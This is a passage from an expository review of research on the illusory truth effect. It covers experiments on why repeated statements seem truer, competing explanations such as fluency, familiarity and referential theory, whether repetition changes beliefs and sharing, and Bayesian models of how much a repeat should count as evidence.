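Some participants might not have realised that a claim was sceptical, so in the second experiment Jiang and colleagues asked people to classify each claim after rating it. Repeated claims that people classed as sceptical still got higher ratings than unrepeated ones, at 3.14 compared with 2.46. Among the 36 participants most alarmed about climate change, repetition raised ratings of sceptical claims from 2.97 to 3.50.

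The midpoint of the scale is 3.5, so these gains mean different things. A rise from 2.46 to 3.14 leaves the average on the "false" side, and Jiang and colleagues describe such claims as seeming "less false". The average of 3.78 in the second experiment is slightly on the "true" side, but that set included claims that some participants did not recognise as sceptical. It also had only four sceptical claims, and each person had seen two of them before. In the first experiment, half of the sceptical claims were true, so a higher rating was not always a mistake.

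Just before reading the claims, the participants had filled in a questionnaire about their views on climate science, which should have brought those views to mind. Jiang and colleagues suggest that the claims may still have been too mild to provoke much resistance, and that presenting them more confrontationally might change the result.

Being reflective or sceptical does not seem to help much either. Jiang and colleagues note that earlier studies did not find a weaker effect among people who scored higher on critical reasoning. A January 2026 study by Shauna Bowes, Lisa Fazio and others found that neither reflectiveness nor scepticism about conspiracy theories weakened the effect, according to the news site Infobae, which was relaying an article in *TIME*. Infobae gives no figures, so it is unclear how small a difference the study could have detected.

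Bowes, a psychologist at the University of Alabama in Huntsville, told *TIME* that even people who tend to analyse claims may find it less implausible that the Earth is a perfect square after hearing it several times. Sarah Barber, who ran the experiments with up to 27 showings, said in the same article that a claim can seem truer without a person believing it. Someone who moves from "definitely false" to "probably false" has shown an illusory truth effect but still thinks the claim is false.

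## Why does repetition make a statement seem truer?

Hasher and colleagues suggested that people use frequency as a criterion of truth, but this leaves open how they do it, since people hardly keep count of how often they have read a claim. The first encounter must have some lasting effect that raises the rating later. It might make the statement easier to process, make it feel familiar, strengthen the links between the ideas in it, or create a belief that the reader never withdraws. These explanations are compatible, and Henderson and colleagues call the precise relationship between the mechanisms they discuss an open question.

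### Ease of processing

Most researchers favour processing fluency. On this account, a reader takes in a sentence with less effort the second time, does not put that ease down to the earlier reading, and treats it as a sign that the sentence is true. Hassan and Barber describe ease as a learned cue. Readers cannot observe whether a claim about lithium is true, but they can feel how easily they take it in, and over the years they have learned that the two tend to go together. In much the same way, people judge how far off a hill is partly by how hazy it looks, which works until the air is unusually clear. (Whether readers are right to rely on ease is a separate matter.)

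If repetition works by making a statement easier to process, anything that makes a statement easier to read should make it seem truer, even on first sight. Reber and Schwarz (1999), in *Effects of Perceptual Fluency on Judgments of Truth*, tested this by showing 229 students 32 statements such as "Osorno is in Chile", half about well-known cities and half about obscure ones. Against the white screen, blue and red statements were easy to read, while green, yellow and light blue ones were harder. The students judged the fainter statements true at chance level and the clearer ones true significantly more often. Colour therefore had an effect without any repetition, but it was small (*d* = 0.13), about a third of the pooled estimate for a repeated statement.

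If people have learned to treat ease as a sign of truth, they should also be able to learn the opposite. Unkelbach (2007), in *Reversing the Truth Effect*, put participants through a learning phase in which statements that were easier to read tended to be false. Participants then judged easy statements less true than difficult ones, reversing the usual effect. In a further experiment, participants learned from colour contrast that ease goes with falsehood, and then judged statements they had seen before less true than new ones. Colour contrast and repetition have little in common except that both make reading easier, so this is the best single piece of evidence for the fluency account.

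Two later experiments cast doubt on the transfer. Participants found it harder to unlearn the link between ease and truth when they trained on repeated statements than when they trained on print colours. A reversal learned from colours also did not extend to repetition, as it should have if clear print and repetition produced the same feeling.

The evidence from colour has become less secure. Hansen, Dechêne and Wänke reported in 2008 that a change in contrast affects truth judgements. The idea is that a clear statement after several faint ones is unexpectedly easy to read and so seems truer. Aktepe and Heck (2025), in *Revisiting the effect of discrepant perceptual fluency on truth judgments*, tried to reproduce this in two online studies that varied how many statements in a row had the same contrast. Participants read the clear statements faster, so the colours had made reading easier,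 but neither the contrast nor the sudden switch affected truth judgements. After pooling their data with the published studies, Aktepe and Heck concluded that the effect of contrast may be less robust than researchers had thought.

Faster reading with no change in judged truth is hard to explain if people judge truth by how easily they process a statement. Defenders of that account can reply that the wrong kind of ease was involved. A review by Schwarz and colleagues (2020) separates perceptual fluency, which depends on things like the clarity of the print or how long a statement stays on the screen, from conceptual fluency, the ease with which people work out what something means. Clear print improves only perceptual fluency, while repetition improves both. A paraphrase keeps most of the gain in conceptual fluency but loses much of the gain in perceptual fluency. The effect is no weaker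 for paraphrases than for exact repeats, and Ye and colleagues take this as a sign that conceptual fluency matters more.

That reply preserves the account but weakens the evidence for it. Experimenters can change the colour of a sentence without changing anything else, but it is much harder to make its meaning easier to grasp without also changing what the reader knows about its subject. If the colour experiments, which were the cleanest test of fluency, do not bear on the kind of ease that matters, the remaining evidence is more open to other explanations.

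People may also need harder statements for comparison before they notice that a repeated one is easy to process, and a reader who sees only repeats has none. *Introducing the Truth Effect Database (TED)*, which describes a collection of raw data from these experiments, cites work by Dechêne and colleagues in which the effect appeared reliably only when easy and difficult statements were mixed. Ye and colleagues found only five effect sizes from designs in which one group rated repeated statements and another rated new ones. These averaged 0.17, less than half the usual figure, but the interval from −0.28 to 0.61 includes both zero and the usual effect.

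### Recognition and familiarity

People might instead judge a claim truer because they think they have met it before. Bacon (1979) found that truth ratings rose when participants believed a statement had appeared earlier, whether or not it had. In *On the relationship between recognition judgments and truth judgments*, Nadarevic and Erdfelder (2025) found that this effect varies with the state of memory behind the recognition judgment, so a firm recollection and a guess need not have the same effect on judged truth.

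The cause and effect in Bacon's finding could also be reversed. Someone who finds a claim plausible for other reasons may conclude that they must have heard it before.

Recognition and fluency are hard to separate because a sentence that is easy to process can feel familiar. Unkelbach and Stahl, in *A multinomial modeling approach to dissociate different components of the truth effect*, used a statistical model to distinguish the effects of deliberate recollection and ease of processing. They concluded that repetition automatically makes a statement easier to process, but that readers can change how they interpret that ease. This fits the later finding by Schmidt and Heck that people rely less on repetition after hearing that most statements are false.

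Ozubko and Fugelsang (2010), in *Remembering Makes Evidence Compelling*, argued that if familiarity is enough to make a claim more convincing, retrieving it from memory should do so too, without anyone repeating it. They tested 257 people at the University of Waterloo with 24 moderately believable claims, such as that a dime has 15 ridges around its edge. Participants rated a second statement in light of each claim, for instance that it is pretty hard to count all the ridges on a dime, and were never asked whether the claims themselves were true. The more convincing they found a claim, the further their rating should move in the direction it supported.

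A control group saw each claim for the first time next to the second statement. Two other groups also saw the claims at this point, but had already read them once or three times. A fourth group had read each claim once and now had to rely on memory. Ratings moved further in the memory group than in the control group (*d* = 0.74) or the group reading the claims for the second time (0.48), and at least as far as in the group reading them for the fourth time. Ratings also moved further in the group that read the claims four times than in the control group (0.51), but reading them twice had no reliable advantage over reading them once (0.16).

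Ozubko and Fugelsang considered whether recalling a claim works as a silent repeat, but one silent repeat should not have as much effect as three extra readings. They suggest that a claim already in memory is easier to process than one on a screen, because the reader does not have to take it in first. They link this to research in which people found arguments they had produced themselves more convincing.

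The experiment has some weak points. Ozubko and Fugelsang told everyone to treat the claims as true, which may have left little room for a single repeat to add anything. They also measured how strongly people applied a claim, which is not quite the same as how true it seemed. Someone who reads "15 ridges" may think 15 is still a fair number to count, while someone who remembers only "not many ridges" has a simpler argument. The participants who relied on memory later recognised 93 per cent of the claims, but people can recognise a claim without recalling its details.

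If familiarity makes statements seem truer, we also need to explain why people don't discount the feeling when its cause is obvious, as when they read the same sentence five minutes earlier in the same experiment. Henderson and colleagues point out that an obvious cause could in principle remove the effect. In their own study, though, the effect was largest in the immediate test, when participants could best remember where they had seen the statements. Its decline over the following month is consistent with a fading feeling of familiarity, but there was no sign in the immediate test that people were correcting for that feeling.

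### Links between ideas

Unkelbach and Rom (2017), in *A referential theory of the repetition-induced truth effect*, explained the effect by the contents of memory rather than by a feeling. The words in a statement bring up memories the reader already has, which Unkelbach and Rom call references. "Lithium is the lightest of all metals" brings up lithium, metals and lightness. On first reading, most people have only weak connections between these references. Reading the statement connects them, so the second time, the reader finds that they already fit together and therefore judges the statement true. In Calio, Musch and Nadarevic's summary of the theory, both the number of references and their coherence matter.

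Hassan and Barber treat this as an explanation of why repetition makes a statement easier to process, which would make ease the messenger and the links in memory the cause. The two theories make different predictions if fluency means ease of perception:

| Statement in the test phase | Perceptual fluency predicts | Referential theory predicts | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| The old meaning in new words | A smaller effect | A similar effect | No sign of a smaller effect |
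| The old concepts, connected in a conflicting way | Some effect, from the shared words | No effect | Udry and Barber argue that there is none |
| A new statement in clearer print | Some effect | No effect | Mixed, from a small effect to none |

The middle row is the most informative. Someone who has read that squid eat whales and then reads that whales eat squid should find the familiar words easier to read, but the earlier sentence reversed who eats whom. Bacon's work offers some support. Participants rated a statement that contradicted an earlier one as less accurate when they noticed the contradiction than when they mistook the statement for a repeat.

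Another result in the theory's favour is that Arkes, Hackett and Boehm found no illusory truth effect for topics that participants claimed to know nothing about. A simple fluency account predicts an effect there, because a sentence on an unknown topic is still easier to read the second time. Referential theory predicts little or no effect, because the reader has few memories for the sentence to connect. The theory also extends naturally to claims that follow from a repeated one, and *Repetition increases the perceived truth of inferred statements* (Zhou and Ding, 2025) offers evidence for this.

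The referential theory does less well at explaining Unkelbach's own reversal. Participants who learned that clearly printed statements tend to be false were then less likely to judge a statement true if they had seen it before, even though the earlier showing should have connected its ideas as usual. A referential theorist has to add that people can also learn to distrust coherence, or cite the later experiments in which the lesson from colours did not carry over. If fluency means ease of understanding, the two theories agree on most of the table, because well-connected ideas are easier to understand. Few experiments could show whether readers relied on the connections or on the resulting ease.

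### Accepting a claim in order to understand it

The psychologist Daniel Gilbert proposed that people at first believe any idea they entertain, and that disbelief takes a further step. *Illusory implications* (2025) explains how this would produce the illusory truth effect. Participants who rate how interesting trivia statements are have no reason to take that further step, so they accept the statements in passing, and some of that belief remains in the test phase. Fluency accounts do not require participants to have believed the statements when they first read them.

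Gilbert's proposal fits the finding that the effect is much weaker when people judge the truth of each statement during exposure, since judging a statement makes them consider rejecting it. The proposal can also be combined with referential theory. Ye and colleagues suggest that people who read a statement for an unrelated purpose may assume it is true and so connect its ideas positively in memory, while those who judge it false may form a connection that counts against it later.

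A question such as "Is lithium the lightest of all metals?" presents an idea without asserting it, so questions can be used to test the proposal that people believe by default. *"Questioning" the truth effect* (Mattavelli, Bianchi and Motterlini, 2025) reports three preregistered experiments in which participants processed largely unknown information in the form of questions. The effect shrank but did not disappear. Neither reading of the proposal easily explains this result. If people accept only what a sentence asserts, questions should produce no effect, and if they accept every idea they entertain, questions should work as well as statements. A mixture of processes would explain the result more easily, with assertion contributing some of the effect and ease of processing or stronger links between ideas contributing the rest.

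The idea that people believe a statement by default when they understand it also does not explain well why new statements are rated less true than repeated ones. Participants must understand the new statements to rate them, so they should accept those too. The idea works only if an older belief has some advantage over a fresh one, perhaps because the reader is no longer wary of it. Further repetitions raise a similar problem. If readers accepted a statement the first time, eight more readings should raise its rating little, yet ratings in Hassan and Barber's experiments kept rising up to about nine showings.

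### Is the cue learned?

The fluency account depends on people having learned that statements that are easy to process tend to be true. *The Effect of Repetition on Truth Judgments Across Development* reports a preregistered experiment with twenty-four 5-year-olds, twenty-four 10-year-olds and 32 adults. The 5-year-olds should show the effect if people learn this link without noticing, but not if learning it requires reflecting on their own thinking, a skill that develops later in childhood. Repetition raised truth judgements in all three groups, and knowledge of the facts did not protect any of them.

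The result makes it unlikely that the effect originates in deliberate reflection. The paper also calls the effect universal and learned at a young age, but a sample of 80 people is limited evidence for such broad claims. Five-year-olds would also show the effect if children accepted by default whatever they understood, or if the tendency to treat ease as a sign of truth were innate. Unkelbach's training experiments are better evidence for learning because they changed how people interpreted ease within a single session.

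For people to learn that ease signals truth, true statements would also have to feel easier than false ones in ordinary life. In five experiments, 712 people found statements they knew to be true easier to read than statements they knew to be false. The difference did not appear for statements whose truth they did not know. People could therefore learn from daily experience that statements they already believe feel easier, which is a weaker lesson than that true statements feel easier.

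The effect of repetition also depends on what people are judging. *Repetition Increases both the Perceived Truth and Fakeness of Information* (Corneille, Mierop and Unkelbach, 2020) found that repetition could make a statement seem more fake as well as more true. When the context of the judgement was left unspecified, repetition made statements seem less false. Corneille and colleagues think people have learned what repetition tends to mean in a given setting. If the ease of processing a repeated statement simply felt pleasant and made people judge more kindly, repetition should never have made a statement seem fake. If repetition strengthened whatever judgement people were asked for, it should have made statements seem more false when the context was unspecified.

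Whether or not it is learned, the cue might work without awareness. People come to like images that they have seen too briefly to notice, which psychologists attribute to ease of processing. In *The evasive truth*, Sasaki, Kobayashi and colleagues (2023) tested whether the same happens with judgments of truth. They flashed a single noun, the topic of a statement, for 30 milliseconds. For one group, a row of Xs came directly before and after the word to hide it. For the other, a short blank screen separated the word from the Xs, so that it remained visible. Each participant was shown 20 topics ten times each and then rated 40 full statements, half of them about those topics. Neither group of 36 rated the statements about the repeated topics as truer than the others.

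Neither the masked nor the visible words had an effect, so the experiment cannot show whether awareness is necessary. The masking was also imperfect, since people in the masked condition of a preliminary experiment with other participants could later pick out the topics well above chance. Sasaki and colleagues wonder whether the effect is weaker among Japanese people, whom researchers have rarely studied. A single noun may also be too little to repeat. An earlier experiment by Begg and colleagues did find an effect after participants had seen only a phrase such as "a hen's body temperature", but that phrase already connects two ideas, as referential theory would require, which a single noun does not do.

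### No second witness

Only one of the proposed mechanisms, source dissociation, involves anything like a second source. Arkes and colleagues suggested that people remember a statement but forget where they met it, then credit it to a source other than the experiment, which makes it more believable. If so, the effect should grow over time as people lose track of where a statement came from. Henderson and colleagues measured a decline instead, so source dissociation can't be the main cause, although it may slow the decline.

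The other mechanisms don't depend on a second source, real or imagined. Repetition makes a sentence easier to read and its ideas better connected, whether it comes from one person or two. In Ozubko and Fugelsang's experiment, the effect occurred without a second showing in the group that worked from memory. A reader could therefore know that both showings came from the same experimenter, count them as one source, and still rate the statement higher the second time.

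## Does repetition change beliefs or only ratings?

Most experiments on the illusory truth effect end with a rating, and a person can raise a rating from 3 to 4 without changing their mind about anything else. Mikell and Powell (2022), in *Does mere exposure to ideas encourage belief in them?*, argue that believing a statement involves more than rating it as true. They draw on philosophers who identify a belief by the behaviour that goes with it. For example, someone who believes it is sunny will also conclude that it is daytime, and may leave the umbrella at home. A belief should also stay the same when the question is worded differently, so a person who calls a statement true will not call it fake a minute later.

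If repetition only makes a statement feel familiar, it matters only when people see the statement again and have to judge it. Someone who had scrolled past a false claim about a vaccine would find the claim more plausible the next time, but it would not affect their view of vaccines in the meantime. If the first reading creates a belief, the claim can also affect new conclusions they draw and decisions they make without seeing it again.

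### Conclusions that people had not seen

Mikell and Powell tested for such a belief with 24 pairs of statements about history. Each pair had a false premise and a second statement that the premise either implied or contradicted. One premise was that the Tour de France had taken place every year since 1903, which implies that it was held during the two world wars (it was not). Another was that no American astronaut had died since the Challenger explosion in 1986, which contradicts the true statement that the space shuttle Columbia disintegrated over Texas in 2003.

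Participants saw some of the premises in the exposure phase. After a set of puzzles, they rated the second statements on a six-point scale, including some whose premises they had not seen. If familiarity drove the ratings, seeing a premise would leave the rating of the second statement unchanged or, because the two share a topic, raise it. To rate the Columbia statement lower after seeing its premise, a participant has to work out that Columbia carried astronauts, that its destruction would have killed them and that 2003 came after 1986.

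*Illusory implications* reports the two experiments from the 2022 paper and adds a third.

| Experiment | Task in the exposure phase | Participants | Shift in the implied direction (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | Judge each statement true or false | 378, including a comparison group | 0.17 (0.02 to 0.34) |
| Second | Rate how interesting each statement is | 286 | 0.38 (0.20 to 0.56) |
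| Third | Pick the statement that the average person would find more believable | 475 | 0.14 (0.01 to 0.27) |

The shift is upwards for statements that the premise implies and downwards for statements that it contradicts. On the log-odds scale that such models normally use, 0.17 multiplies the odds of a higher rating by about 1.2, and 0.38 multiplies them by about 1.5. For a statement that half of people would otherwise accept, the changes in the three experiments would be about four, nine and three percentage points. The model also included a general boost for any statement whose premise people had seen, estimated at between 0.07 and 0.13, with intervals that included zero.

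In the second experiment, ratings of the repeated premises rose by 0.52, so ratings of the second statements changed about three quarters as much. The first experiment found no reliable difference between repeated and new premises, probably because people had already judged the truth of the repeated ones in the exposure phase.

The second and third experiments each addressed a weakness in the one before. In the first, people who had called a premise true might have rated its consequence higher just to be consistent. People in the second were therefore not asked about truth until the test, where the consequences came before the premises. The third included a reminder with every item that the statements could be false, and a check that people had understood. The shift was almost the same (0.16) without the 119 people who suspected a hidden purpose or guessed what it was.

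The intervals for the first and third experiments only just exclude zero. A simpler analysis of the third, which sorted the answers into "true" and "false", gave an interval from −0.03 to 0.30. The effect is small but probably real, because it appeared in all three experiments and in some smaller, earlier ones.

One of those earlier experiments, by Unkelbach and Rom, is strong evidence against an explanation based on ease of processing. Their 89 participants responded faster to contradictions of statements they had seen than to new statements, but rated the contradictions less true.

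In the first experiment, Mikell and Powell also told about 100 people that the premises were facts. This group's ratings of the second statements shifted by 0.53, about three times as much as the ratings of people who had encountered the premises in a quiz. People therefore seem to give some weight to a statement when they don't know whether it is true, but much less than they give to one they have reason to accept.

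That partial weight could reconcile the two sides of the dispute over Gilbert's proposal that people at first believe whatever they understand. Hasson (2005) found that people recognised words implied by a preceding statement faster when they had heard that the statement was true than when it was false or its truth was unknown. This suggests that people can understand a claim without believing it. Pantazi and colleagues, however, point out that people tend to believe information even after a warning that it is inaccurate.

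Some of this partial belief may be reasonable. Suppose an event could have happened in any of six cities, all equally likely, and a quiz in which half the statements are true names Vienna. The probability of the quiz naming Vienna is 0.5 if Vienna is right and 0.5 × 0.2, or 0.1, if another city is right, since a false statement could name any of the five wrong cities. The likelihood ratio of 5 raises the reader's confidence in Vienna from one in six to one in two.

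Such reasoning could explain part of the shift in the second statements, because only some participants had read the premise. The problem is smaller for claims that something always or never happened, which have only one alternative.

It is also unclear how long the inferences last. In *Hearing a statement now and believing the opposite later*, Garcia-Marques, Silva and colleagues (2015) had 58 people judge statements that looked like earlier ones but contradicted them. Someone who had read that crocodiles sleep with their eyes closed might later read that they sleep with their eyes open. After a few minutes, people rated the contradictions less true than new statements, but after a week they rated them truer, as the researchers had predicted. The meaning of the first statement had apparently faded, while its wording still felt familiar.

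Henderson and colleagues found that repetition can raise a statement's ratings for a month, so familiarity may well outlast the belief. Mikell and Powell tested people only in the same session. Their participants had also read each premise just once before judging what followed from it, so the experiments measure the effect of a single reading and do not show whether further repetition would increase it.

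### When the question changes

Repetition can make people more likely to call a statement fake news, which is the opposite of what we would expect if it made them believe the statement. In *Repetition Increases both the Perceived Truth and Fakeness of Information*, Corneille and colleagues asked 49 people whether each of 40 statements had been used as fake news on social media. People said yes to 52 per cent of the repeated statements and 42 per cent of the new ones. In a second experiment with 152 people, the figures were 56 and 41 per cent. The pattern was the same for true and false statements.

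This result is weaker evidence against a change in belief than it seems. The question is partly about circulation, and someone who finds a statement familiar may suppose it has been going round on social media without having any view on its truth. Participants also knew before seeing the first list that they would be looking for fake news, so they may have read the list with suspicion.

The third experiment is more informative because the question differed by only one word between groups. Of 200 people, about half judged whether each statement was true and the others judged whether it was false. Repetition raised the share of "true" judgements from 51 to 69 per cent and lowered the share of "false" judgements from 48 to 40 per cent. Both groups accepted repeated statements more often, as they would if repetition had produced belief. But a belief should have affected both groups equally, and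 the effect was 18 points for people judging truth and only 8 for people judging falsehood.

Corneille and colleagues suggest that repetition might also make people more willing to say yes to any question. If that tendency adds to the effect in one group and subtracts the same amount in the other, repetition changed the judgement by 13 points and the willingness to say yes by 5. On this reading, most of the effect does not depend on which question is asked, but the usual question makes it look larger than it is.

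*The illusory certainty* reports data from 247 people showing that, ten minutes after exposure, repetition increased people's confidence even when they answered "false". If repetition had made them believe the statement a little more, they should have been less sure that it was false. One possible explanation is that people who leaned only weakly towards "false" switched to "true" after the repetition, so that those who still answered "false" were the more confident ones. Alternatively, familiarity may make any answer feel more secure, in which case part of the effect of repetition is not increased belief in the statement.

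### Paying for correct answers

Participants in an unpaid quiz have little reason to think hard, so their answers may reflect carelessness. Speckmann and Unkelbach (2021), in *Monetary incentives do not reduce the repetition-induced truth effect*, recruited 321 people on a university campus and showed them 60 trivia statements for 1.5 seconds each. Participants then judged those statements and 60 new ones as true or false. One group could win or lose 10 cents per answer, up to a total of 12 euros. A second group played for half as much, and a third received only the basic fee.

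Participants judged 63 per cent of the repeated statements true, compared with 51 per cent of the new ones. The gap was 12.1 percentage points in the paid groups and 13.4 in the unpaid group. In an unplanned analysis, the data were about six times as likely if payment did not change the effect as if it did. The paid groups took about half a second longer per answer, so they were apparently trying harder, but all three groups got between 51 and 53 per cent right.

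In *Illusory Truth Occurs Even with Incentives for Accuracy*, Brashier and Rand (2021) also found the illusory truth effect in two experiments with 1,188 people, even when they reminded participants of the possible reward for accuracy at every item.

Paying participants for correct answers is a weaker test than it seems, because Speckmann and Unkelbach's participants lost almost no money by relying on repetition. Half of the repeated statements were true, so someone who knew none of the answers and said "true" to every repeated statement would on average have earned as much as someone who tossed a coin. People lose money by relying on repetition only when they could otherwise have judged the statement correctly. Schmidt and Heck offered money for judging such statements in two of their experiments, and repetition still increased acceptance of known falsehoods.

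These results make carelessness an unlikely explanation. People will act on a repeated statement by betting small sums on it. But they may be betting on how familiar it feels at that moment, so the bet does not show that they believed it before they were asked.

### Sharing and other behaviour

Vellani, Zheng and colleagues (2023), in *The illusory truth effect leads to the spread of misinformation*, tested whether repetition makes people more willing to share a statement. In the first experiment, 160 people read 30 health statements, then rated those and 30 new ones from 1 to 100 for truth and for how much they wanted to share them with people who might do a similar task the next day. Repetition raised the average truth rating from 56.8 to 60.5 and the sharing rating from 38.8 to 41.0. In the second experiment, 100 people imagined running a Twitter account about general knowledge, and repetition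 raised their average willingness to post a statement from 2.30 to 2.43 on a six-point scale.

Vellani and colleagues then tested whether people shared repeated statements more because they thought them truer. In the first experiment, repetition increased sharing by 2.23 points, but it had no remaining effect (−0.22 points) once the analysis accounted for truth ratings. They conclude that perceived accuracy fully explains the effect. The second experiment supports this less clearly, because the estimated remaining effect (0.16) was as large as the total but too imprecise to distinguish from zero.

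The analysis is also correlational, since Vellani and colleagues did not change perceived accuracy independently of repetition. The same people gave both ratings to the same statements in one session, and many may simply have kept their answers consistent.

Repetition affects sharing much less than truth does. In the first experiment, sharing ratings were 26 points higher for true statements than for false ones, while repetition added about two points to both. Participants did not post anything to real accounts.

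Research on real choices mostly concerns misinformation in general, where the claim may come with an argument or a frightening story, so we can learn little from it about what repetition adds. In three experiments reported in *Measuring the effects of misinformation exposure and beliefs on behavioural intentions*, de Saint Laurent, Murphy and colleagues (2022) found that seeing a single piece of true or false information about COVID-19 vaccines did not significantly change people's willingness to get vaccinated. *Using Psychological Science to Understand and Fight Health Misinformation*, a consensus statement of the American Psychological Association, describes a randomised trial in which five social media posts slightly reduced the number of people who would "definitely" vaccinate. The statement concludes that the average effect of misinformation on intentions is small.

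Clearer changes in behaviour come from a much stronger intervention than repetition. *Debriefing works* describes studies in which researchers tricked people into believing that a particular food had once made them ill, and many of them then refused the food when offered it. This shows that a false belief planted in a laboratory can guide action, but deceiving people about their own past goes far beyond showing them a sentence twice.

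The best evidence that incidental exposure changes beliefs is therefore that people rate true statements lower after seeing claims that contradict them. This evidence supports only a small change that lasts at least a few minutes. The evidence that repetition changes what people do is much weaker. A direct test would vary how often people see a claim and then record a choice in which the claim does not appear.

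## What should a Bayesian reader conclude from a repeated statement?

Under Bayes' rule, the word "illusory" fits only some repeats, because the weight of a repeat as evidence is given by its likelihood ratio, which depends on how the repeat came about. Someone who reads the same sentence twice may have seen a report and a copy of it, two reports by people who had each checked the claim, or one speaker repeating a point.

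### Copies and separate witnesses

Suppose a reader gives a statement a 50 per cent chance of being true and then hears it from a source that is right 70 per cent of the time. The source would assert the statement with probability 0.7 if it were true and 0.3 if it were false, so the likelihood ratio is 0.7 / 0.3, or about 2.33. The odds rise from 1:1 to about 2.33:1, a probability of 70 per cent.

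In the uninformative-repetition model, the reader treats a repeated statement as a copy, like a second print of the same newspaper page. The printer would have made that copy whether or not the story was true, so the repeat has a likelihood ratio of 1, and the reader's belief stays at 70 per cent however many times they hear the statement.

In the independent-sources model, the reader treats every repeat as the report of another witness, who is also right 70 per cent of the time and whose mistakes have nothing to do with anyone else's. The probabilities of the separate reports then multiply. If the statement is true, *n* witnesses all assert it with probability 0.7ⁿ, and if it is false, with probability 0.3ⁿ. Dividing one by the other gives

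odds after *n* hearings = odds before × (0.7 / 0.3)ⁿ

| Hearings | Uninformative-repetition model | Independent-sources model |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 70% | 70% |
| 2 | 70% | 84% |
| 3 | 70% | 93% |
| 10 | 70% | 99.98% |

When participants give their ratings, they have encountered each new statement once and each repeated one at least twice. The uninformative-repetition model therefore predicts no difference in ratings, while the independent-sources model, with these numbers, predicts a difference of 14 percentage points. Henderson and colleagues measured a difference of about 6 points, if their scale runs evenly from 0 to 100 per cent.

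Assuming weaker witnesses would shrink the gap that the independent-sources model predicts. If witnesses were right only 57 per cent of the time, the gap between one hearing and two would be about 7 points. But even weak evidence adds up quickly when it keeps arriving, and people's ratings don't rise that quickly. The next table shows the average ratings from the experiment in which Hassan and Barber showed statements up to 27 times, converted from a six-point scale to a scale of 0 to 100 per cent. The last column shows the ratings we would expect if every showing multiplied the odds by about 1.7, as the first one did.

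| Showings before the test | Average rating, as a percentage | Uninformative-repetition model | Independent-sources model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 53% | 53% | 53% |
| 1 | 65% | 53% | 65% |
| 9 | 76% | 53% | 99% |
| 18 | 74% | 53% | over 99.9% |
| 27 | 77% | 53% | over 99.9% |

These people fit neither model. Repetition raised their belief in a statement, which it should not do for a reader who treats the repeats as copies. Their belief then almost stopped rising at a point where a reader who treated the repeats as separate reports would have been close to certain.

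Suppose a reader thinks it equally likely that the later reports are all copies of the first and that they are all independent. The probability of *n* matching reports is then 0.5 × 0.7 + 0.5 × 0.7ⁿ if the statement is true, and the same expression with 0.3 in place of 0.7 if it is false. The reader's belief rises from 70 per cent after one report to 75 after two and 76 after three, then falls to 75 after four and 71 after nine. It falls because nine independent witnesses of this quality would all assert a true statement only about 4 per cent of the time, so nine matching reports are mostly a sign of copying.

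So a reader who follows Bayes' rule exactly can become a few points more confident in a statement after the first repeat or two, and barely any more confident after the rest. Experiments find an effect of roughly this size and shape, except that Hassan and Barber's participants showed no lasting decline. This similarity doesn't show that people reason this way, but it does mean that a small effect that levels off doesn't prove irrationality when the reader has reason to be unsure where the repeats come from.

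### One source that is mostly right

A repeated statement often comes from the same source as the original. In *The Not So Illusory Truth Effect*, Orchinik, Rand and Bhui argue that such a repeat can still be evidence if the source is credible, meaning likely to tell the truth, but sometimes makes errors. If the source never erred, its first assertion would settle the matter and a repeat could add nothing.

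The model has six quantities. The source could make *z* true statements and *w* false ones, and it makes *m* statements altogether. Its credibility is α. The reader has seen one particular statement *n* times, and γ is how plausible that statement was to begin with.

A simple version of the argument follows from one assumption about how the source speaks. On each occasion it picks a statement at random from the whole pool, and any given true statement is α times as likely to come up as any given false one. The weights of all the statements add up to *z*α + *w*, so the probability that a particular statement comes up on one occasion is

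α / (*z*α + *w*) if it is true

1 / (*z*α + *w*) if it is false

With α above 1, each truth has a better chance than each falsehood every time the source speaks, so truths recur more often. If the statement came up *n* times and something else came up on the other *m* − *n* occasions, Bayes' rule gives

odds after = γ / (1 − γ) × αⁿ × [(*z*α + *w* − α) / (*z*α + *w* − 1)]ᵐ⁻ⁿ

When α is above 1, the term αⁿ raises the odds for each time the statement appeared. The term in square brackets is then slightly below 1, so it lowers the odds a little for each time the source chose something else.

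Suppose the pool holds 100 true and 100 false statements, α is 3, and the source speaks 100 times. The source then tells the truth 75 per cent of the time (300 / 400). The table gives the reader's belief in one statement for three starting plausibilities.

| Times the statement appeared | Starting at 20% | Starting at 50% | Starting at 80% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 13% | 38% | 71% |
| 1 | 31% | 65% | 88% |
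| 2 | 58% | 85% | 96% |
| 3 | 81% | 94% | 99% |

Orchinik and colleagues claim that their model accounts for the basic effect and three other findings listed in their poster: each further repetition adds less, the effect is larger for implausible statements, and people believe new statements less. The table shows all four. Belief rises down every column, and the gains in the middle column shrink from 27 points to 20 and then 10. Going from one appearance to two adds 27 points to a statement that started at 20 per cent, but 8 to one that started at 80. A statement that never came up ends below where it started, because a truthful source with 100 chances to mention it would have been somewhat more likely to do so if it were true.

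The claim about implausible statements does not hold for extremely implausible ones. A statement that starts at 0.1 per cent would reach about 0.2 per cent after one appearance and 0.6 per cent after two, a change too small for any rating scale to detect. If each repeat has a likelihood ratio of 3, the gain is largest for statements that start at about 37 per cent. With a ratio of 1.4, it is largest at about 46 per cent, close to the middle of the range, where experiments have found the largest gains. Over that middle range, a constant ratio of about 1.4 also gives nearly the same results as the constant shift in underlying belief that Aktepe and Heck favoured. A Bayesian reader who took each repeat as weak evidence would therefore show much the same pattern across plausible and implausible claims as real participants do.

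The penalty for new statements is harder to find in the data. In the table it is 12 points, almost as large as the 15-point credit for a first appearance. But in the study by Henderson and colleagues, new statements averaged slightly above the midpoint of the scale. Some other studies have found that people doubt new statements a little, but much less than they favour familiar ones.

The size of the effect is the bigger difficulty. In the example, every appearance triples the odds, while the experiments suggest a factor between 1.3 and 1.7. The formula gives that factor only if α is also between 1.3 and 1.7, and with equal numbers of true and false statements in the pool, such a source would be right only 57 to 63 per cent of the time. That is low for an argument that starts from trustworthy sources. The gains also shrink in the formula only because belief is approaching 100 per cent, whereas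 belief among Hassan and Barber's participants levelled off between 70 and 80 per cent. In this simple form, the credible-source model resembles the independent-sources model, with one speaker who draws afresh each time in place of many witnesses, and neither explains this levelling off.

The random-draw assumption is doubtful because people tend to keep making the same mistakes. Someone who believes that the Great Wall of China is visible from the Moon will repeat the claim with the same confidence and for the same reason, so hearing it from them again gives a listener no new evidence.

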